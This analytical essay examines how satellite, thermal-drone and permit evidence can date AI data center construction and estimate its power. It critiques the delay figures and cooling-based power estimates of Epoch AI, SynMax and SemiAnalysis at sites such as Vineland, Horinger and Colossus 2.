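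| April 21, 2025 | Khazna | Steel structures complete, first phase due December 2026 |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Google Earth | Pale material, probably concrete, over a dark base layer |
| August 22, 2025 | Google Earth | Thin metal supports, except in the easternmost part |
| November 13, 2025 | Sentinel-2 | Roof well advanced |

The claim about breaking ground was true. The satellite image from the day of the announcement already shows the perimeter and the disturbed soil.

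The schedule is harder to explain, because 15 months from the announcement would be January 2026, after the third quarter of 2025. The two statements agree only if Khazna counted the 15 months from a start between April and June 2024. That is possible given the fenced yards in the May image, and a closer look at the free images from that spring could test it.

The Federation calls the timetable aggressive because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. That comparison is a little unfair because it includes the concept stage, which Khazna had finished by the time it broke ground. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months, and 15 months is within that range. The image of August 22, 2025 is better evidence against the timetable. It shows the hall with no roof over its metal supports and part of the foundation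 still bare, so Khazna could not have been about to open it, with 39 days left in the third quarter.

By then the company had already set a later date. In its April 2025 release, reproduced in DC Post MEA's *Khazna Breaks Ground On Two AI-Ready Data Centers In Abu Dhabi* (2025), it said the steel structures were complete and the initial phase was due in December 2026, more than a year after the original date for the whole facility. MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* repeated both statements.

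The Federation rejects the claim about the steel, but the first image it cites was taken on April 3, 18 days before the April 21 release. The image shows only that the steel was unfinished on that date. The claim looks doubtful, because finishing a very large foundation and putting up a frame on it in 18 days would be extraordinarily fast, but only an image taken after April 21 can contradict it.

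In later images from May 28 and June 10, five and seven weeks after the release, the Federation sees slabs on top of a dark foundation layer. On August 22, four months after the release, the easternmost foundation still had nothing standing on it. A finished frame would still have been standing, so if "steel structures" means the frame of the whole hall, the claim was false in April.

Khazna may have used the phrase to mean only the steel for the initial phase, perhaps at the western end, since the same sentence in the release goes on to discuss that phase. It might also have meant that a factory had finished making the parts. The Federation accepts that the company may define the term differently, but concludes that the release was optimistic or strategically timed. The images show that most readers would have misunderstood the building's progress, but on their own they don't support that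 conclusion, because they can't show what Khazna intended.

Six months after the release, S&P Global (2025) expected the site to be operational by the second half of 2026, which fits the December date. BriefGlance's *Khazna's 100MW Liquid-Cooled AI Data Hub Sets New Standard in the UAE* (2026) reports a Tier III certification, but that certification covers the design documents, so it doesn't help date the building.

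### The claim that 40 percent of projects are late

The delay at Ajman is a single case and may just be bad luck. The Financial Times published an analysis of projects across the United States, based on SynMax's satellite data, on April 16, 2026 (PYMNTS, *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*). According to Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026), nearly 40 percent of the US projects due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late, and builders hadn't started on more than 60 percent of those due in 2027.

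According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, SynMax looks for milestones such as clearing and foundations, then checks them against public statements, permits and interviews. The article doesn't give the number of projects behind the 40% figure or their share of capacity, which matters because a late 20 MW building would count as much as a late gigawatt campus.

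The main example is a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI. Images from early April 2026 showed cleared land for six of the ten planned buildings and visible construction on only one. SynMax estimated that the first building would be finished no earlier than December 2026, while the pace of comparable projects suggested late 2027. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County, also linked to OpenAI, had one building under construction, and the Abilene site was on track.

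The companies disagreed. OpenAI said its build-out was on schedule, Oracle said each of its data centers for OpenAI was on time, and SB Energy said the same of Milam County. A project can be on schedule under its contract even if it misses the date in its press release. None of the replies quoted by Tom's Hardware gives a completion date for a building, so images can't disprove them.

SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) defines a delay by comparing construction progress with the online date in a company's earnings guidance or in the database of SynMax's partner IIR Energy. If those dates were unrealistic from the start, many projects will count as late even if nothing went wrong on site.

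SynMax has since published a test of its forecasts, using the 168 projects that were supposed to come online by the end of June 2026. For 12 of them, the reported date was earlier than SynMax's earliest estimate, and 11 of those missed the reported date. With only 12 projects, the true rate could be anywhere from about 62 percent to nearly 100 percent. Of the 100 projects with reported dates before SynMax's median estimate, 66 missed, accounting for 69 percent of the group's capacity. Predicting a miss for every project on the full list would have been right for half the capacity.

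SynMax also assessed its own work and had posted the results by June 19, before the period ended. The startup dates in its comparison usually specify only a quarter, which is about as long as the three-month delay in the Financial Times' headline, so many borderline cases could be classified either way.

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, disputes Bloomberg's claim, based on Sightline Climate data, that half of the year's US capacity is delayed or canceled. Sightline counted about 5 gigawatts under construction out of 12 expected in 2026. SemiAnalysis finds more than 5 gigawatts at the two largest cloud companies alone. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1 percent for buildings large cloud companies develop themselves, and by less than 5 percent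 for buildings that developers rent out.

SemiAnalysis and SynMax can both be right. SynMax measures projects against their announced dates, while SemiAnalysis had already put many of the doubtful projects in 2028 or later, so its total doesn't change when they don't appear in 2026. Both companies sell forecasts and have an interest in other people's forecasts being wrong. The 40 percent figure seems plausible as a measure of projects against their announced dates, but it is a poor estimate of how much computing capacity will be missing at the end of the year.

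In a June post, SynMax found several projects ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, but also about 4.5 gigawatts deferred to late 2027. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers* lists about 2 gigawatts due in 2026 on land that nobody had yet cleared. At typical build times of a year or more, that capacity will be late.

### Projecting the next building

The simplest way to forecast a building's completion is to assume that it will take as long as the previous one. Epoch AI does this for a site with three buildings and cleared land for more. Building 3 took one year and eight months from foundation to operation. If Building 4's foundation started in late May 2026, the building would begin operating on January 23, 2028. Epoch AI then adds roughly six months for Building 5, which gives July 23, 2028.

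The exact day comes from the arithmetic and says nothing about precision. If the new foundation started between a1 and a2, the limits are

earliest completion = a1 + (f1 − s2)

latest completion = a2 + (f2 − s1)

where the terms in brackets are the shortest and longest durations of the earlier building. Three dating intervals now add up. If each is 30 days wide, the projection covers 90 days, even if the builder works at exactly the same speed both times. SynMax instead takes the fastest, average and slowest timelines from past projects to produce an earliest, median and latest date. This is safer than relying on one earlier building, although the next project can always be slower than the slowest so far.

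A data center's exterior can also be finished long before the facility is ready. DataOne's data center in Vineland, New Jersey, was supposed to have 50 MW ready by September 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the shell went up very quickly, and that month an executive said delivery was imminent. But satellite images showed only the first batch of chillers, enough for 25 MW, being installed on the roof. The second batch was still not fully in place on December 15, and SemiAnalysis estimates that the 50 MW were complete in January or February 2026. An opening date projected from the roof's completion would have been months too early.

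A projection also fails when work stops. Epoch AI notes that construction of the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin paused in January 2025, and infers that it will take longer than Microsoft first planned. An analyst can't estimate the length of that pause from the first phase. If a building normally takes 20 months and work stops for nine, a completion date projected before the pause will be nine months too early, and restarting work may add further delay.

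Pauses are often easier to see before the roof goes on. If images from June 1 and June 11 differ, and every later image matches the second one, visible work stopped between those dates. It takes several more clear images to distinguish a pause from a slow week. Once the roof is on, months without visible change are normal because the electricians and pipefitters are working inside. SynMax scores each project's progress every week from 0 to 2 and gives half weight to anything before the first structure (*Vulcan the World's Only Weekly Observational Construction Intelligence Platform*). Several zeros in a row while the steel frame is still open are a good reason to discard the old projection.

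Cleared land is better evidence that a building will open than of when it will open. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* calls clearing a highly reliable sign that a project will eventually be completed, but warns that the wait for the first structure varies widely. SynMax's *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is* describes a chip-packaging plant in Taiwan where archaeological work caused an 18-month gap between clearing and the first structures.

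Some delays have causes away from the construction site. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* reported structural work and graded building pads at OpenAI's Stargate campus in New Mexico, with no completed roofs, and projected completion in 2028. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects first power only in 2029, because the campus depends on a gas pipeline that has run into trouble with federal regulators. Images of the halls would not show this problem, and the campus could be without gas for two years even if crews finished every building on time.

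### Letting a program do the dating

Following thousands of sites by eye is slow, but programs already date simpler kinds of construction. *Global Renewables Watch* runs its detection model on quarterly satellite images from late 2017 to mid-2024 and assigns each new solar farm or wind turbine a construction date based on the quarter in which it first appears. This applies the same dating interval method to hundreds of thousands of installations.

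Quarterly images limit how precisely construction can be dated. If a solar farm is absent from the first quarter's composite and present in the second's, the two pictures could have been taken as close together as March 31 and April 1 or as far apart as January 1 and June 30, so the dating interval may be almost six months. That is fine for charting a country's solar capacity, but too coarse for deciding whether a data center is three months late.

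A data hall is also harder to date than a solar farm, because the program has to recognize a sequence of stages. SMART is the closer comparison. Its main dataset has 1,174 construction sites larger than 8,000 m². The sites have a median of 35 labeled observations over an average of about two years, or one every three weeks. Goldberg and colleagues reported in 2023 that it was still difficult to classify the phases and predict when construction would end. Programs have improved a lot since then, and SemiAnalysis now uses one trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images. The U.S. Census Bureau is experimenting with using satellite images to collect its construction statistics, observing whole permit areas instead of a sample of permits.

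SMART scores a program by the average number of days between its date for a phase and the labeled date. But the labels also come from images, and the dataset marks the time between two phases as unknown because no image shows exactly when one ended and the next began. If the images on either side of that gap are three weeks apart, a program that is ten days off may be as accurate as the person who labeled them. A fair test needs sites where someone recorded the dates on the ground, for example in a builder's daily log.

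## Telling a running building from a finished one

A data hall can look finished from outside for months before it starts running, while crews connect the power, install the racks, attach the cooling pipes and network cables, and test everything under load.

Sometimes an analyst's only evidence that a building is running is how long ago it appeared finished. At one site, Epoch AI judged that Building 2 was running on November 19, 2024, because eight months had passed since the roof was complete and the cooling towers looked just finished. An image from March 2025 showed no obvious construction. The judgment added 79 MW to the site's estimated IT power. It may well be right, but the building would have looked the same if it were finished but not yet running because a transformer was late.

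Turning fans, water vapor and heat are better evidence because they come from working equipment, but they can also appear before the servers arrive. Crews usually test the power and cooling beforehand with load banks, which are large electric heaters that stand in for servers. A test normally lasts days or weeks, so signs of activity in two images taken several months apart are much stronger evidence than a sign in one.

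### Colored fans

Many satellites record red, green and blue light with separate sensor strips, which pass over the same ground at slightly different moments as the satellite moves. Software then lines up the colors. This works for anything that stays still, but a moving object appears in a different place in each color. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (Keto and Watters, 2024) includes an example image in which one airplane at San Diego's airport appears three times.

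Fan blades leave similar ghosts on a smaller scale. The angle a fan turns between two colors is

angle in degrees = 6 × turns per minute × lag in seconds

because one turn per minute is 6 degrees per second. Suppose one of Google's 5.5 m fans in Omaha makes 100 turns a minute and the lag is 0.1 seconds. The fan turns 60 degrees between the two colors. The tips of its blades move 2.9 m, or almost ten pixels in a 30 cm image, which is plenty to produce colored fringes.

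The 0.1-second lag is an assumption, and real lags vary by satellite. Keto and Watters calculate about 0.39 seconds between neighboring strips on Planet's SuperDove satellites, and cite 0.2 seconds between the black-and-white and color images of an older satellite, QuickBird. The same fan would turn 234 and 120 degrees in those times. But SuperDove's pixels are about 4 m wide, so the whole fan would cover little more than one. An analyst can see that a fan is turning without knowing the lag, but needs it to estimate the fan's speed.

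A turning fan may also leave no fringe. A fan with six identical blades looks the same after every 60 degrees of rotation, so in the example each blade would be where its neighbor had been, and the colors would line up. With five blades, the pattern would be 12 degrees out of line and a fringe would appear. A fan without a fringe may therefore be still or turning at a speed that makes the colors line up.

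Color fringes are a more useful sign for cooling towers than for air-cooled chillers, which have smaller fans. On the sharpest commercial satellites, color pixels are about four times as wide as black-and-white ones. A 30 cm color image blends the two, and its colors come from pixels about 1.2 m wide. A 5.5 m cooling-tower fan spans four or five of these, so its fringe tends to be a smear of color. A 0.9 m chiller fan is smaller than a single color pixel.

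Keto and Watters warn that a stationary object high above the ground can appear to move, as clouds often do, because the software aligns the colors at ground level. This hardly matters for a fan on a roof. By their formula, a fixed object 20 m up, seen from a satellite 500 km high, appears to move at about 0.3 m per second, while the fan's blade tips move at 29. Poor alignment of the colors is a more likely cause of false fringes. An analyst can check for it by looking at the rims of the towers and the edges of nearby roofs. If those have fringes too, the fringes on the fans aren't evidence that the fans are turning.

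Wind can turn an unpowered fan and make an idle building look like it is running, though it usually turns the fan slowly. At 10 turns a minute, the blade tips would move only about one 30 cm pixel in 0.1 seconds. In cold weather, a running building can look idle because operators slow or stop some fans when the outside air is cold enough to do most of the cooling. A busy hall in January may therefore have fewer moving fans than a half-empty one in July.

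Epoch AI considers how many fans show color fringes. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* records fringes on a small number of Building 1's fans but still counts 0 MW, with construction equipment on site and unfinished land around Building 2. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* counts 133 MW after fringes appeared on many fans and cars were parked at the entrances of both buildings. Treating the two cases differently seems right, but neither entry gives the number of fans, so another analyst can't tell how many still count as "a small number." The Federation of American Scientists makes the broader complaint that Epoch AI's published method doesn't detail how to analyze the images.

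### Vapor, cars and cranes

A cooling tower blows out warm air that is almost saturated with water vapor. When that air meets cold air, some of the vapor condenses into a white plume. A plume directly above a tower's fans is good evidence that the tower is removing heat, and Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* treats visible steam as clear evidence that two buildings are running. The plume should be traceable to the fans, because exhaust from boilers and generators also turns white in winter.

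A missing plume is much weaker evidence than a visible one. On a hot, dry afternoon, a tower at full load may have no visible plume, and air-cooled chillers never produce one. A missing plume is informative mainly when another tower nearby has one at the same time, since both are in the same weather. Plume size is a poor measure of load because it also depends on temperature, humidity and wind.

Where cars are parked helps show what the people at a site are doing. Builders often park by the hundred on bare ground near their site offices, while the permanent staff, who are far fewer, park in marked spaces near the door. But the crews who install servers may use the marked spaces before the building opens. Most high-resolution satellites pass in the late morning, when the day shift is in. An image taken during a shift change can include both shifts' cars, and one taken on a Sunday or during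 Chinese New Year may include hardly any, even though the servers are running. The fairest comparison is between images from the same weekday and roughly the same hour.

A crane's disappearance suggests that the heavy lifting is over, which is evidence that the building is finished but not that it is running. A crane can also disappear from an image because crews lower mobile cranes in high winds. A crane over a hall doesn't prove that the hall is idle, because one half can run while crews are still lifting cooling units onto the other.

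### What a thermal camera measures

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, and an analyst has to assume how well the surface radiates to convert that measurement into a temperature. Paint, concrete and most roofing radiate well. Bare, shiny metal radiates poorly and mostly reflects the cold sky, so a steel pipe full of hot water can look cold.

HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, has a mid-wave infrared sensor with pixels 3.5 m wide (SatVu, 2026). A chiller 2.4 m wide fills at most 69 percent of a pixel's width, so a chiller 10 °C warmer than the roof warms the pixel by at most about 7 °C. The opening of one 0.9 m fan fills 5 percent of a pixel's area and, at the same temperature difference, warms it by half a degree. The satellite can show which hall or row of chillers is warm, but usually not which units. A thermal camera on a low-flying drone can tell individual units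 apart.

Sunlight is the main source of confusion. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* record, HotSat-2 crosses the equator at noon local time, when a dark roof can be far hotter than the air. Mid-wave sensors also pick up some reflected sunlight. The satellite crosses again around midnight, on the other half of its orbit, and night images are much better for distinguishing machinery heat from solar heat.

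Even a perfect temperature wouldn't reveal the load. A cooling unit warms the air passing through it by

temperature rise = heat removed / (air density × specific heat of air × airflow)

A unit that removes 1 MW of heat with 70 m³ of air per second warms the air by 1,000,000 / (1.2 × 1,005 × 70), or about 12 °C. If the load falls by half and the controls halve the airflow, the air leaving the unit is as warm as before.

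| Heat removed | Airflow | Temperature rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 70 m³/s | 12 °C |
| 0.5 MW | 35 m³/s | 12 °C |
| 0.5 MW | 70 m³/s | 6 °C |
| 0.1 MW | 70 m³/s | 1 °C |

A warm cooling unit is removing some heat, but the amount could vary several-fold at the same temperature. Estimating the load would require knowing the airflow, which a thermal image doesn't record.

SatVu's best-known image of this kind shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) claims that the heat of chillers, transformers and electrical yards makes clear which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and in its announcement SatVu doesn't name the mine, date the image or give a measured load to compare with it. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms has a 700 MW mine in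 Rockdale, and says the image most likely dates from 2023. That date is almost certainly right, because HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, and its replacement had not launched when SatVu announced the image. The image was therefore about two years old or more when SatVu advertised it as showing "near-real-time activity".

Nobody seems to have published an independent test comparing the image with the mine's electricity use in the same hour. Texas bitcoin mines often shut down for a few hours when power is expensive, so a section that was cold in the image could have been running later that night. The image makes it plausible that a satellite can distinguish the hot and cold parts of a very large site, but "dormant" remains SatVu's interpretation. The first HotSat-2 images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), don't resolve this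 because they show energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia.

### Three flights over Vineland

The thermal surveys of DataOne's site in Vineland, New Jersey, have had more outside scrutiny. On March 9, 2026, SynMax flew a thermal drone over the first building, DC01, which has a planned capacity of 50 MW. IIR Energy's database listed the building as operational since October 2025. Cooling equipment was in place across the roof, but SynMax found it uniformly cold and concluded that the building wasn't energized. This too is a vendor's claim, as SynMax sells competing forecasts.

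| Date | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Maintenance logs | First gas generators apparently turned on |
| October 31, 2025 | Industry database | DC01 in service |
| November 2025 | Company filing | First block of capacity delivered |
| January 2026 | Satellite image | 32 cooling units on the roof |
| February 2026 | Company filing | Second block delivered |
| March 9, 2026 | Thermal drone | Roof equipment cold |
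| June 3, 2026 | Thermal drone | Roof equipment cold |
| June 25, 2026 | Thermal drone | 25 of 62 generators hot, parts of the roof equipment warm |
| August 2026 | Thermal drone, different operator | At least 45 of 62 generators running |

Nebius, the cloud company that rents the site and supplies Microsoft from it, disputes that the project is late. Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland* quotes the company's statement to the Financial Times that it had delivered on time all the capacity due to Microsoft so far. However, "delivered" may refer to a contractual milestone, and a customer can accept capacity before putting much load on it.

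Two other groups had also concluded that the building was at least partly running. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the first 25 MW around October 2025, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* estimates that the building became operational around early 2026, with 50 MW. Both relied on installed chillers and company disclosures. SynMax also saw the chillers, but they were cold. These observations are compatible. The groups disagree about whether installed cooling equipment is enough to call a building operational, and at Vineland it probably wasn't.

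A cold roof is strong evidence that the building is not running at full load. At 50 MW, each of the 32 units would be removing about 1.6 MW of heat, which is hard to miss on a March day in New Jersey. A small load is easier to miss. The local utility supplies only about 5 MW, and if the operator spread that load over all the units with every fan at full speed, the air would warm by only about 1 °C (last row of the earlier table). Operators would normally run fewer units, and those would be warm, but a few megawatts of early servers remain possible.

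SynMax's *Still Cold* (2026) reports the same result on June 3, attributes the warmer patches to sunlight on the roof and bare metal, and calls the absence of heat definitive. That is too strong, especially as neither write-up gives the air temperature or the time of the flight. SynMax also writes that a data center operating at 50 MW rejects between 50 and 170 MW of heat, depending on its PUE. The upper figure would need a PUE of 3.4, while Epoch AI assumes 1.4 for this building. The mistake doesn't affect the thermal images, but it is a reason to be wary of how certain the accompanying text is.

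The more serious omission is the generator yard, about 500 m southeast of the halls. With so little power from the utility, DC01 couldn't have run near 50 MW without the generators, yet SynMax's accounts of the March and June 3 flights cover only the buildings. Simon reports that, according to maintenance logs, the first generators appear to have been turned on in October. A couple living less than a mile away had complained about noise since November. In March, other residents posted videos of a persistent hum, which Cleanview says could have come from engine tests, construction or cooling equipment. A thermal image of the yard taken in March would have narrowed down the source.

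SynMax photographed the yard on June 25. SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report (Clone)* (2026) identifies hot exhaust stacks on 25 of the 62 generators, which shows that those generators were running but not how much power they were producing. Some sections of DC01's cooling equipment were warm while others were cool, which SynMax takes as a sign of partial load. It estimates that the running generators were producing 35 to 50 MW, but at the 1 to 1.5 MW it gives as a typical rating, 25 generators would produce only 25 to 38 MW at full output.

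Simon's thermal flight in August, the best outside check, confirms that the site was running by then. It can't confirm the cold readings of March 9 and June 3, and nobody else appears to have published a thermal survey from either date. If SynMax read its images correctly, DC01 took on a substantial load in the 22 days between June 3 and June 25, at least seven months after the date in the database.

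SynMax's other surveys don't always find a delay. Epoch AI had judged from a September 26, 2025 satellite image that Buildings 1 and 2 at Abilene were likely fully operational, and SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that thermal drone imagery showed both running. SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 Operational* describes heat coming from a building on July 31, about four months before its reported start in late November. The building may have opened early, but a load-bank test would also have produced heat.

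### Huawei's Horinger campus, building by building

Few sites have as detailed a public record as Huawei's campus in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones, called West, South and North. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of clearing in all three to October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony. Headlines are a poor guide to later progress. China Daily's *Huawei Cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* is about a campus that Huawei had not yet completed.

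Epoch AI leaves the North Zone out of its AI estimate because the zone has too little cooling for AI work. For the other six buildings, the table lists what was visible and, separately, the date Epoch AI gives for operation. The last column shows the increase in the site's estimated IT power on that date.

| Building | Visible in images | Operation | IT power added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Complete on February 24, 2025; fringes on some fans on June 11, 2025; vapor on March 5, 2026 | June 11, 2025, inferred | 42 MW |
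| 4 (South) | Complete except for several cooling towers on February 24, 2025; towers but no vapor, and a crane, on March 5, 2026; fringes and parked cars on May 12, 2026 | May 12, 2026, inferred | 45 MW |
| 5 (South) | Shell under construction on February 24, 2025; almost complete on May 12, 2026; fringes on some fans on August 18, 2026 | August 18, 2026, inferred | 83 MW |
| 2 (West) | Shell under construction on February 24, 2025; complete with some equipment around it on June 7, 2026; little activity on August 18 | December 22, 2026, forecast | 46 MW |
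| 6 (South) | Under construction on August 18, 2026 | February 17, 2028, forecast | 135 MW |
| 3 (West) | Not started on August 18, 2026 | none given | none |

The evidence for Building 1 is the best of the six. Its fans had colored fringes in an image from June 11, 2025, and its towers had vapor above them almost nine months later, which is too long for a test. The starting date is less certain. The building was already complete on February 24, so it could have started at any point in the 107 days before the June image. It could also have started earlier, since Epoch AI doesn't say whether the fans were spinning in February, and motionless fans wouldn't prove much during an Inner Mongolian winter.

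On March 5, 2026, vapor was rising from some of Building 1's towers but not from Building 4's. Weather is unlikely to explain the difference, since both buildings were observed on the same day. Epoch AI inferred from this difference and the crane that Building 4 wasn't yet running at full capacity, which leaves open the possibility that it was partly running. By May 12, there were fringes on some of the fans and cars parked between the main building and the generator enclosure. If Building 4 had reached full operation by then, it did so within the 68 days between the two dates.

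For Building 5, Epoch AI relies on structural completion and on fringes in a single image. This is the weakest evidence for any of the three buildings it considers operational, yet Building 5 accounts for almost half of the site's current 170 MW. A load-bank test in August could have looked the same. An image from this winter showing vapor over Building 5's towers would greatly strengthen the case that it is operating.

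In all three cases, Epoch AI adds the building's whole estimated power on the day of the image. Fringes on some of the fans show that a building is running, but not that it has reached that level. Epoch AI also assumes that the racks are about 76 percent full, which is the reported rate for the wider Horinger New Area and can't be checked from an image. Cottier and Bye give the campus up to 286 MW of IT power capacity for AI, while the first four buildings to open total 216 MW in the timeline. The 76 percent assumption probably explains the difference, since 216 / 0.76 is about 284.

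Epoch AI's date for Building 2, December 22, 2026, is a forecast based on a local government announcement that the building had completed an acceptance filing around September 23. Epoch AI assumes that the filing corresponds to structural completion, then allows three months to install the servers. But Building 2 already looked complete on June 7, with some construction equipment around it. If crews began installing servers then, the three months would have ended in early September.

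The campus's history gives mixed support for the three-month allowance. Building 5 went from almost complete to apparently running within 98 days, which fits. Building 4 took more than a year to reach the same point after an image showed it complete except for several towers, presumably in part because it had to wait for them. The allowance is reasonable for a building with all its cooling in place and its servers ready to ship, but a shortage of chips or a late power connection would make it too short. An analyst testing the forecast in January should look for vapor first, since many of the fans may be idle in the cold.

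Epoch AI's opening date for Building 6, February 17, 2028, is a longer-range forecast. It is based on the average of two durations from the start of the shell to operation: about two years, based on earlier buildings at Horinger, and an estimated 550 days for a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus. If two years means 730 days, the average is 640 days, and the shell must have started around May 18, 2026. Using only the Horinger figure would move the opening to mid-May 2028, while using only the Wuhu figure would move it to mid-November 2027. More than a third of the projected campus, 135 MW, depends on this forecast.

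## Estimating power from cooling and electrical equipment

The type, number and size of a site's cooling units indicate how much heat they can remove, and so roughly how much power the servers can use. Epoch AI bases many of its power estimates on this cooling capacity and compares the results with evidence from generators, substations and documents where it can. Color fringes around a fan in an image show that it is turning.

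### The cooling model

To build its model, Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. It found that a unit's capacity is closely related to features visible from above, such as its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The model estimates an air-cooled chiller's capacity from its number of fans, and uses a separate calculation for cooling towers.

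Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for the heat from power supplies and lighting, and lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

Suppose a site has 60 chillers of 1.7 MW each, a cooling overhead of 1.1 and a peak PUE of 1.4. The chillers can remove 102 MW of heat, which supports about 93 MW of IT power (102 / 1.1). Facility power is about 130 MW (93 × 1.4).

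Without evidence about a particular site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. It cites an Uptime Institute average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW, and Google's average of 1.09 in 2025. Those averages describe energy use over a period, and peak PUE should be slightly higher because cooling equipment works hardest on hot days. Using 1.4 where 1.2 is correct raises the estimate of facility power by 17 percent.

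A measurement error repeated on every unit throws off the estimate more than a small miscount of the units. Missing one chiller out of 60 lowers the estimate by less than 2 percent. But if a blurred image leads the analyst to count 22 fans on every chiller instead of 24, the estimate falls by about 8 percent, assuming capacity is proportional to the number of fans. With cooling towers, the main risk is mismeasuring the fan diameter, because airflow depends on the fan's area. Measuring a 5.5 m fan one 30 cm pixel too wide overstates its area by 11 percent.

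### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5 m fans. Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document lists a nominal water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one cooling-tower ton, a unit of heat removal equal to 15,000 BTU per hour, or 4,396 watts. The conversion is therefore

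144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The model's result is within 1 percent of this, but the permit figure is a nominal rating, and nobody measured the heat. The convention assumes the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. If it cooled by 12 °F, the same flow would carry away 20 percent more heat.

We also can't infer much about the servers from the match. With a peak PUE of 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling would support between 175 and 210.5 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building, less than half the low end of that range. It cites the air permit as a source but doesn't explain the difference.

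Some of the gap could come from the definition of a cooling-tower ton, which is 15,000 BTU per hour. That is 3,000 more than an ordinary ton of refrigeration, to allow for heat from the chiller's compressor. If Google's towers serve chillers, only about 169 MW of the 212 MW comes from the building. Some towers may be spares, or Google may have sized the plant for denser chips than it first installed. The permitted flow may also cover more than the building in the picture, in which case the close match is partly luck.

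The Omaha example is therefore good evidence that the model can estimate a cooling tower's capacity, but not that it can derive IT power from that capacity, since Epoch AI's own listing gives a much lower figure than the formula would.

### How large the errors are

In November 2025, Epoch AI wrote that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". Its methodology gives three error figures, which measure different things. The last column of the table converts each one into a range for a site with a modeled capacity of 100 MW.

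| Error figure | What it measures | Range for a 100 MW estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a factor of 2 | How far actual cooling capacity can differ from the model, judging by specifications | 50–200 MW |
| 77% to 118% | The model's predictions as a share of reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips | 85–130 MW |
| Within a factor of 1.4, 80% of the time | The likely error of any one IT power estimate | 71–140 MW |

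The factor of 2 comes from the operating point, the conditions a unit works under. A cooler without refrigeration removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the water and the outside air. With water at 40 °C, it can remove about twice as much heat when the air is at 20 °C as when it is at 30 °C. An analyst looking at the roof does not know which conditions the designers planned for. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice.

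The much better-looking range of 77 to 118 percent does not come from an independent test. According to a footnote, the largest error was higher at first, and Epoch AI then tuned the model using the reference data as well as theoretical considerations. Tuning a model to a set of sites makes it fit those sites better, whether or not it improves the estimate for the next one, so a fair test would use sites that were not used in the tuning. Some of the reference values are also estimates. Epoch AI calls its results near-perfect in the two cases where it obtained an actual cooling capacity, but two cases are too few to establish an error rate.

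The factor of 1.4 is the best one to quote for a single site. Even so, the top of the range is about twice the bottom, and one estimate in five falls outside it.

Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, provides a somewhat better test. Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from September 8, 2025, and estimated that they could support 200 MW. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* had counted 119 on August 22 and also put their capacity at roughly 200 MW. SpaceX's later stock-market filing describes the first group of chips at the site as using about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone and adds 14 percent for other IT equipment, which gives 239 MW. The cooling estimate was 84 percent of that figure.

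That is a respectable result, though Elon Musk had posted about the site before the filing. Epoch AI's cooling-based estimate for June 2026 was also close, at about 850 MW compared with 946 MW in the listing. By then Epoch AI was using the filing to interpret the images, so the second comparison is weaker evidence.

An estimate with a large error can still settle a dispute if the competing claims are far enough apart. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* cites satellite evidence of only 350 MW of cooling. Even if the true capacity were twice that, it would be 700 MW, well short of 1 GW. But a 350 MW estimate with that much error couldn't show whether a site claiming 400 MW had exaggerated.

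The model is also more reliable for measuring a site's progress than its size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that Building 4 had about 80 percent of its chillers on January 15, 2026. If the chillers are identical, that percentage doesn't depend on their capacity, so it can be accurate even when the estimate in megawatts is far off.

### Misidentified and missing cooling equipment

All three error figures are of little use if the analyst applies the model to the wrong equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

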